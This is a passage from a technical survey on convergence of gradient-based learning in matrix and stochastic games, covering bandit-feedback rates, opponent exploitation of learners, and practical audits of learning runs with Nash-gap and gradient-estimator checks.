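
*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) has players use the average of another algorithm's policies as their current policy. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, a player with exact gradients can use its actions' payoffs against two successive averages to calculate their payoffs against the opponent's latest unaveraged policy. The calculation subtracts t − 1 times the old payoff from t times the new one, so it multiplies any error by about t. With reward-only feedback, the method therefore needs an extra step to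 estimate the payoffs accurately, and its rate drops to t^(−1/5).

The two methods in *The Harder Path* reach a rate of t^(−1/4), but one works well only near a final round that the players fix in advance. In the other, players alternate between exploring and using their best estimate, and they need a shared random number to switch at the same time.

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed both conditions in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. In place of entropy, they use the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities as the bonus. The players shrink their step size like t^(−3/4) and the bonus strength like t^(−1/4). Each round removes a fraction of the squared error proportional to the product of the two, 1/t, while noise adds a term of order t^(−3/2), the square of the step size. By Chung's lemma, the squared error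 then shrinks like t^(−1/2) and the gap like t^(−1/4).

The logarithm matters because of rare actions, whose estimates can reach 1/p for an action with probability p. Mirror descent, the update that these methods use, scales down the movement of rare actions according to the bonus:

- With an ordinary Euclidean step, the squared effect of the estimate is 1/p², and its average is 1/p, which has no upper limit.
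- With entropy, the squared effect is 1/p. Its average is bounded, but a single round can still have a very large effect.
- With the logarithm, the squared effect is at most 1 in every round.

The logarithm therefore makes high-probability guarantees much easier to prove. The bound still scales poorly with the number of actions. Zhang calculates that the proof gives a gap of order d²·t^(−1/4), so ten actions per player would raise the 10,000 rounds in the table to about a trillion.

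### Stochastic games from rewards alone

In a stochastic game, a player also has to estimate the value of each next state, and these values change as both players learn. In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved that a version of optimistic gradient play converges in zero-sum stochastic games with observed rewards. In 2024 Zaiwei Chen and colleagues did the same for players who move gradually towards a smoothed best reply. Both guarantees have a rate of t^(−1/8) and apply to the final policy of a run organised in batches or nested loops. Cai and colleagues proved a guarantee for the policy in every round of a single continuous run, at a rate slightly slower than t^(−1/9).

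Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, improved this to t^(−1/4). For a gap of 0.1 and constants of one, the requirement falls from more than a billion steps to 10,000. The method treats each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with the estimated value of the next state. The players learn this game with the logarithmic bonus. They must not change the value estimates too quickly, or the policies would chase a moving target, but slow estimates delay everything else. Zhang resolves the conflict in three ways:

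1. A fast moving average tracks the rewards and next-state values that the player observes in each state.
2. The values that define the one-shot games move towards this average in small, capped steps, and only after the players have visited every state since the last change.
3. The bonus shrinks more slowly whenever the values lag behind the average.

The players don't need to see each other's actions or agree to learn at different speeds. If only one player uses the method, that player still learns a best reply to any opponent whose policy converges.

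The guarantee requires that, from any state and under any fixed policies, play reaches every other state within a bounded expected time. The transitions of the two-state game again violate this condition. The leading factor in the bound is also large, about 270 with two actions per player, a discount factor of 0.8 and an expected time of at most 10 steps to reach any state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 5, and the bound falls below 5 only after about nine million steps, even ignoring the hidden constants and logarithms.

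### What a strategic opponent can extract

All these results assume that both players learn. An opponent who knows the learner's update rule can instead use that rule to plan. One example is matching pennies against a player 2 who uses lazy projection with step size η and starts at 1/2.

Player 1 plays heads and earns nothing on average. Player 2 would have done better with tails, so it raises its probability of tails to 1/2 + η. Player 1 then plays tails and earns 2η on average, and player 2's running totals return to their starting values. Player 1 can repeat this forever and earn an average of η per round, although no fixed strategy could earn more than zero in the long run. Even if player 2 shrinks its step size as 1/√t, player 1 still collects about 200 over 10,000 rounds.

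Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, ask whether noise in a learner's payoff totals protects it from its opponent. They study follow-the-regularised-leader methods in one-shot zero-sum games and measure the opponent's surplus, which is its expected total payoff above the value of the game. The learner's regret bounds this surplus, so the opponent's gain per round goes to zero if the learner has sublinear regret. In matching pennies, zero-mean noise drawn afresh each round does not reduce the surplus as long as the learner's probabilities stay strictly between 0 and 1, because the learner's response is then linear in its payoff totals and the noise averages out.

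They find three sources of surplus when the learner's steps shrink:

- **Delay.** An opponent who always plays the same strategy profits only while the learner still uses inferior replies. Under mild conditions, this earns at most a constant, however long the game lasts.
- **Selection.** If several replies are equally good against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, the learner's regulariser and the noise determine the mixture it settles on. That mixture may be exploitable. In the modified pennies game above, a learner with little noise settles at 1/2 instead of 1/3, and an opponent in the role of player 1 could earn 1/3 per round more than the value by playing heads. The learner would soon react to a full switch, so the opponent leans only slightly towards heads, and by less and less. Its surplus grows at least in proportion to 1/η_T, where η_T is the learner's step size in the last round.
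- **Movement.** The alternating strategy earns at least an amount proportional to the sum of the step sizes, if the learner stays responsive.

Faster-shrinking steps therefore reduce the gains from movement but increase the gains from selection. With steps of order t^(−1/2), both gains are of order √T, the same as without noise.

Accumulated noise can protect the learner. If the steps shrink more slowly than t^(−1/2), the noise pushes the learner towards pure actions, much as in the model of Cauvin and colleagues, and small changes in payoffs then hardly move it. In matching pennies, this limits the opponent's surplus to order √T. With steps of order t^(−1/4), the surplus over a million rounds is, up to constants, about 1,000, compared with about 30,000 against a learner without noise.

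These results cover an opponent that knows the payoffs and the learner's update rule, never sees the noise, and fixes its whole plan in advance. The selection strategy also requires the opponent to predict the learner's average response accurately. An opponent that sees the learner's actions might do better, and the √T limit in matching pennies does not apply to it.

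## Testing a learning run against the assumptions

The guarantees in the previous sections depend on quantities that players cannot see while they learn, such as the true gradient and the Nash gap. An experimenter who knows the rules of a small game can compute them and check a learning run step by step.

### Start with the exact gradient

Freeze everyone's policies. Let r(s) be player i's average reward in state s, and P(s, s′) the chance that s′ comes next if play continues. In the two-state game, the values and visits solve two sets of linear equations:

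V(s) = r(s) + 0.8 · Σ P(s, s′)V(s′), summed over s′

d(s′) = ρ(s′) + 0.8 · Σ d(s)P(s, s′), summed over s

When both players choose actions by coin toss, the first set of equations is V_G = 0.475 + 0.8(0.25V_G + 0.75V_B) and V_B = 0.05 + 0.8(0.25V_G + 0.75V_B), so V_G = 1.1 and V_B = 0.675. The second set gives 1.5 visits to G and 3.5 to B. Looking one step ahead from the state values gives the action values, and multiplying these by the visits to each state gives the gradient.

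Two checks catch most programming errors. First, the visits must add up to the average episode length, which is 5 here. Second, a small change in policy must change the value by about the gradient times the size of the policy change. For example, if player 1 raises its probability of C in B from 0.5 to 0.501, its value should rise by about 0.000245.

The next step is to run the learner with these exact gradients as a control, using the planned starting policies and step sizes. If the learner cycles or ends at a poor equilibrium, more accurate gradient estimates alone are unlikely to help.

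### Measure the estimator during training

The test uses policies saved at several points in the run, say after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 episodes. At each checkpoint, the saved policies play many episodes without updating, and each episode gives one gradient estimate. The average of these estimates is used to measure the bias, and their spread to measure the noise. The test compares the gaps between actions rather than single components, because REINFORCE shifts the components by a common amount.

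The table gives the results for one-episode REINFORCE estimates in the two-state game when both players explore at rate 0.1. These results come from exact equations for the moments, so they contain no sampling error.

| Policies | State | Average estimated gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-C | G | 0.90 towards C | 62 |
| Always-C | B | 0.37 towards C | 21 |
| Always-D | G | 0.10 towards D | 2.1 |
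| Always-D | B | 0.42 towards D | 10.5 |

The noise is far larger at the better equilibrium because REINFORCE scales its gradient estimate by the episode's total reward, and cooperators earn about five times as much as defectors.

With this much noise, measuring the bias by sampling takes many episodes. At always-C, the bias of the gap in G is 0.27, and bringing the standard error down to a third of that takes over 450,000 episodes. For REINFORCE, the bias can be computed without sampling, because it comes only from exploration and equals the difference between two exact gradients, one at the executed policies and one at π_n. Sampling is then needed only to test the code.

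On a log-log plot of the bias and the standard deviation against n, the slopes estimate −ℓ_b and ℓ_σ, the exponents in the conditions p + ℓ_b > 1 and p − ℓ_σ > 1/2. With an exploration rate of 1/√n, for example, the bias bound falls by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold increase in n, while the bound on the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.8. The fit covers only the range of the measurements. If the bias shrinks for a million episodes and then levels off, a fit to the first million will not show the change.

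### Compute the Nash gap

For each player, we hold the other players' policies fixed and solve the remaining one-player problem. We then take the largest gain that any player could get by switching policies. In the two-state game, this requires checking four candidate policies per player.

The Nash gap is worth computing for both the learned and the executed policies. If both players have learned always-C but still explore at rate 0.1, the learned policies have a Nash gap of zero and the executed policies have a gap of 0.06.

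Some experiments report a substitute for the Nash gap. In the grid test of *Gradient play in stochastic games*, Zhang, Ren and Li plot the largest advantage of any single action. At the coin-tossing profile of the two-state game, the largest advantage is 0.04, while the Nash gap is 0.184. A player who deviates collects the advantage on every visit, so the Nash gap can exceed the largest advantage by a factor of up to the average episode length.

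Exact best replies can be computed in fairly large games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents programs that do this for five two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, such as a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's marks. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, or distinct records of what a player has seen and done, and one computation takes 30 to 90 seconds. The paper measures exploitability, which is half the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. Matches between learners are a poor replacement for exploitability, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

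### Repeat the run

It helps to vary the starting policies and the random seeds separately. Runs with exact gradients from different starts show which equilibrium learning reaches from each region, and runs with different seeds from the same start show how noise affects learning.

A few seeds give little evidence about reliability. Zhang, Ren and Li estimated the share of runs that reached cooperation from groups of 100 starts. In the case with a 48 per cent share, the estimates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across groups, which is what chance alone produces. Even if all 60 of 60 runs converge, the data only rule out failure rates above about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

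Tuning and final evaluation need separate seeds. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings per algorithm and game with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten fresh seeds. The best of 50 settings scores well partly by luck, and rerunning it with fresh seeds removes that advantage.

An experiment should report the last, best and average policies separately, because they can be at very different distances from equilibrium. When exact gradient play spirals outwards in matching pennies, the last policy is far from equilibrium, the average is close to it, and the best policy in the run is the first one. It also matters which equilibrium the comparison uses. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that the best policy of a run approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game. An experiment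 based on that result should also report the last policy and the Nash gap in the original game.

### Telling four failures apart

| Failure | What the records show | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | The Nash gap rises and falls without shrinking, and the policies repeat the same sequence | Exact gradients from the same start also cycle |
| Slow convergence | The Nash gap keeps shrinking, but ever more slowly | Exact gradients from the current policies lead to the nearby equilibrium, and larger steps get there sooner |
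| Early lock-in | A player always takes one action, its policy no longer moves, and the Nash gap stays well above zero | The exact gradient favours an action that the player never tries |
| Escape | The policies stay near an equilibrium for a long time and then leave within a few episodes | Most reruns from a checkpoint before the jump, with new seeds, stay |

A run that ends at always-D belongs in none of these rows. Its Nash gap is zero, so the learning worked, but the players reached a poor equilibrium, which is visible only in the rewards.

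Shrinking step sizes can make a cycle look like convergence. With step sizes of 0.1/n, one full cycle in matching pennies takes about 25 trillion updates, so the policies appear to have settled in any practical run. The Nash gap stays large, which shows that they have not reached an equilibrium. Plotting the policies against the sum of the step sizes instead of the number of episodes also helps, because a cycle then moves at a steady speed.

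With constant step sizes and noisy gradients, the players may hover near an equilibrium or drift away from it. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* contains a simple model of each case. Two players each control one number and follow their gradients in continuous time, with noise of strength σ. If each gradient points straight back to the equilibrium, the root-mean-square distance from it settles at σ. If the game is bilinear, like matching pennies with unbounded strategies, the mean squared distance grows by 2σ² per unit of time forever. Doubling the length of a run therefore separates the two cases, because the distance keeps growing only in the second.

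In a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, noise can also make a player appear locked in to one action. The player may switch to another if the run continues, as learners do in the noise model of Cauvin and colleagues.

### An audit: REINFORCE with steps of 0.1/n^0.6

One claim to test is that two players learn a Nash equilibrium of the two-state game using REINFORCE with step size 0.1/n^0.6 and a constant exploration rate of 0.1.

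The noise condition holds. Constant exploration keeps the variance bounded, so ℓ_σ is zero and p − ℓ_σ is 0.6. The bias condition fails. The bias never shrinks, so ℓ_b is zero and p + ℓ_b is also 0.6, but the theorem requires more than 1. Reducing exploration over time would not satisfy both conditions at this step size, because the exponent r would have to be both above 0.4 and below 0.2.

The run meets the assumptions for a modified game in which 10 per cent of every player's moves are random. REINFORCE gives unbiased gradients for this game, up to a constant factor, and the local theorem applies to it with p = 0.6. In the table above, the average gaps still favour C at always-C and D at always-D, so both remain strict equilibria of the modified game. The learned policies can therefore converge to an exact Nash policy of the original game, although the theorem for the original game does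 not cover them. The executed policies cannot, and their Nash gap remains about 0.06 at always-C and 0.03 at always-D.

The theorem also requires γ to be small enough, and 0.1 is much too large. The squared step sizes add up to 0.056. Multiplied by the variance at always-C, this gives accumulated noise in the probability of C in G with a standard deviation of about 7, although a probability can change by at most 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would require a γ of about 0.0007. The gradient would then take nearly two million episodes to raise that probability by 0.25, even with the full gap of 0.90.

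With γ = 0.1, a random-walk approximation suggests that the players could stay near always-D but not near always-C. Near a corner of the policy set, the gradient pushes the probability of the equilibrium action towards 1, while noise pushes it back. The approximation puts the average distance from 1 at the step size times the variance, divided by four times the gap. After 10,000 episodes, the step size is 0.0004. At always-C, this gives a distance of 0.43 in G, far more than the 0.23 at which the gradient stops favouring cooperation. At always-D, the distances are 0.004 in G and 0.03 in B.

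At that stage, then, the players cannot stay at always-C but can stay at always-D. By the time the steps are small enough for them to stay at always-C, most runs have probably settled on defection, where they would earn about 0.54 per episode instead of 2.80. This is an estimate that could be tested with a few hundred seeds. The claim needs a smaller γ, a larger p, fading exploration, a baseline to cut the noise, and a start inside the region that leads to cooperation.

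### Experiments with exact and sampled learning

Sampling can reverse the ranking of algorithms, even for a single learner. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares three methods in a game with one player, one state and fixed rewards. All three use softmax policies, which make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a score.

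| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Error shrinks like 1/t | Converges to the best action in probability |
| Natural policy gradient | Error shrinks exponentially | Can settle on a worse action |
| Normalised policy gradient | Error shrinks exponentially | Can settle on a worse action |

The natural policy gradient, which many practical methods build on, updates each action's score by adding the step size times the action's reward. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.5, the step size is 1 and the learner starts with an equal chance of choosing either. With exact gradients, the worse action's probability falls below 0.00005 after 20 updates. With sampled gradients, the learner raises only the score of the action it took, by the reward divided by that action's probability. If it takes the worse action first, that action's probability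 rises to 0.73, then to 0.84 after a second time and 0.91 after a third. Multiplying the probabilities of taking the worse action every time shows that about 24 per cent of runs never try the better one.

Mei and colleagues measure this tendency with the committal rate, which is how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the learner draws that action forever. If the gap to 1 shrinks faster than 1/t^α for some α above 1, the learner has a positive chance of never trying another action. For ordinary softmax gradients, the gap shrinks only like 1/t, and that chance is zero. Projected REINFORCE without exploration is worse than either, since a single update can raise the probability to exactly 1.

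They also prove a trade-off for a broad class of methods that have no advance information about which actions are good. Such a method can converge to the best action with certainty or converge faster than 1/t, but not both. A practical remedy is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If a quarter of runs fail, the probability that five runs all fail is about 0.1 per cent. This is harder to apply in a game, where the best run for one player may be the worst for another. The results also assume rewards without noise.

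In some games, sampling improves the outcome. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents that remember the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and learn action values by temporal-difference learning, not policy gradients. The cooperative equilibrium is "win-stay, lose-shift": players cooperate if both made the same choice in the previous round and defect otherwise.

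With deterministic updates that average over all chance events, at most 40 to 50 per cent of random starts led to this equilibrium. When the agents learned from batches of a few thousand sampled steps, over 80 per cent of 1,000 runs reached it. The shares of the two other equilibria first rose and then fell, so Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that noise dislodged players from those more easily than from cooperation. Noise has the opposite effect in the audit above, because REINFORCE is noisiest where the players cooperate. Whether noise promotes cooperation therefore depends on how the noise varies between equilibria, which an experimenter can measure at checkpoints.

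Zhang, Ren and Li used exact gradients in a prisoner's dilemma and a small coordination game, and sampled gradients only on the grid, so their tests do not isolate the effect of sampling. On the grid, their theorem would require over 27 trillion steps per update, even with every other factor at its most favourable value, but the agents used 10,000.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven sampled methods in 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. Three were general policy gradient methods, including PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The other four came from game theory and were based on best replies, regret or regularisation. None of these four outperformed the general methods, which had the lowest exploitability overall.

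The general methods include an entropy bonus, and Rudolph and colleagues used a larger one than is typical for single agents. This may explain the apparent conflict with the cycling of plain gradient play. They stress that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one variant of each older approach, and that longer training might change the ranking.

### What deep multi-agent training changes

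Giannou and colleagues leave neural-network policies to future work. Several features of deep training each break a specific assumption of the theory.

**Shared parameters** break gradient dominance, because a player can no longer change its behaviour in one state alone. As an extreme case, suppose each player's network must use the same probability of C in both states of the two-state game. When both players choose about 0.44, the incentive to play D in G exactly cancels the incentive to play C in B, so the gradient is zero. The profile is stationary for the networks but is not a Nash equilibrium of the game, because a player who could defect in G and cooperate in B would gain about 0.15.

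**Learned critics** break the condition that bias shrinks unless their error goes to zero. If the error persists, ℓ_b is zero, as with constant exploration. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found that critics in single-agent training fail to fit the true value function. An experimenter can estimate a critic's error by comparing its predictions with average returns under frozen policies.

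**Gradient clipping** shortens any estimate above a set length, which can bias noisy estimates. Suppose a player takes an action worth 0.5 with probability 0.9 and one worth 1 with probability 0.1. REINFORCE gives an estimate of 0.56 when the player takes the worse action and 10 when it takes the better one. With zero for the action not taken, these average to the correct values, 0.5 and 1. If the player clips estimates at 2, the average for the better action falls to 0.2 while the other stays at 0.5. The average update then favours the worse action, whatever the step size.

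**Adaptive step sizes**, as in the optimiser Adam, divide each component of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. The theorems assume that every player fixes a step size in advance and uses it for all components. Adam's step size depends on past noise and differs between parameters, so the update can point in a different direction from the gradient.

**Constant step sizes** violate the condition on accumulated noise because the sum of γ_n²σ_n² is infinite. According to *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, they are still more common in practice than shrinking step sizes, which make learning very slow.

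In large networks, the exact gradient is impractical to compute, but a very large sample can approximate it. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) uses this approach to test single agents that learn with PPO. At 20 checkpoints, it approximates the true gradient with 10 million samples and measures how closely the training estimates align with it. The estimates were much less accurate for the policy gradient than for the critic gradient.

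A test that needs less computation compares gradient estimates with each other. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) reports the alignment between 30 estimates at two points in the training of a simulated hopping robot. This detects noise but not bias, because estimates that share the same error can still agree. A large-sample estimate also contains the critic's error if it uses the same critic as the training estimates.
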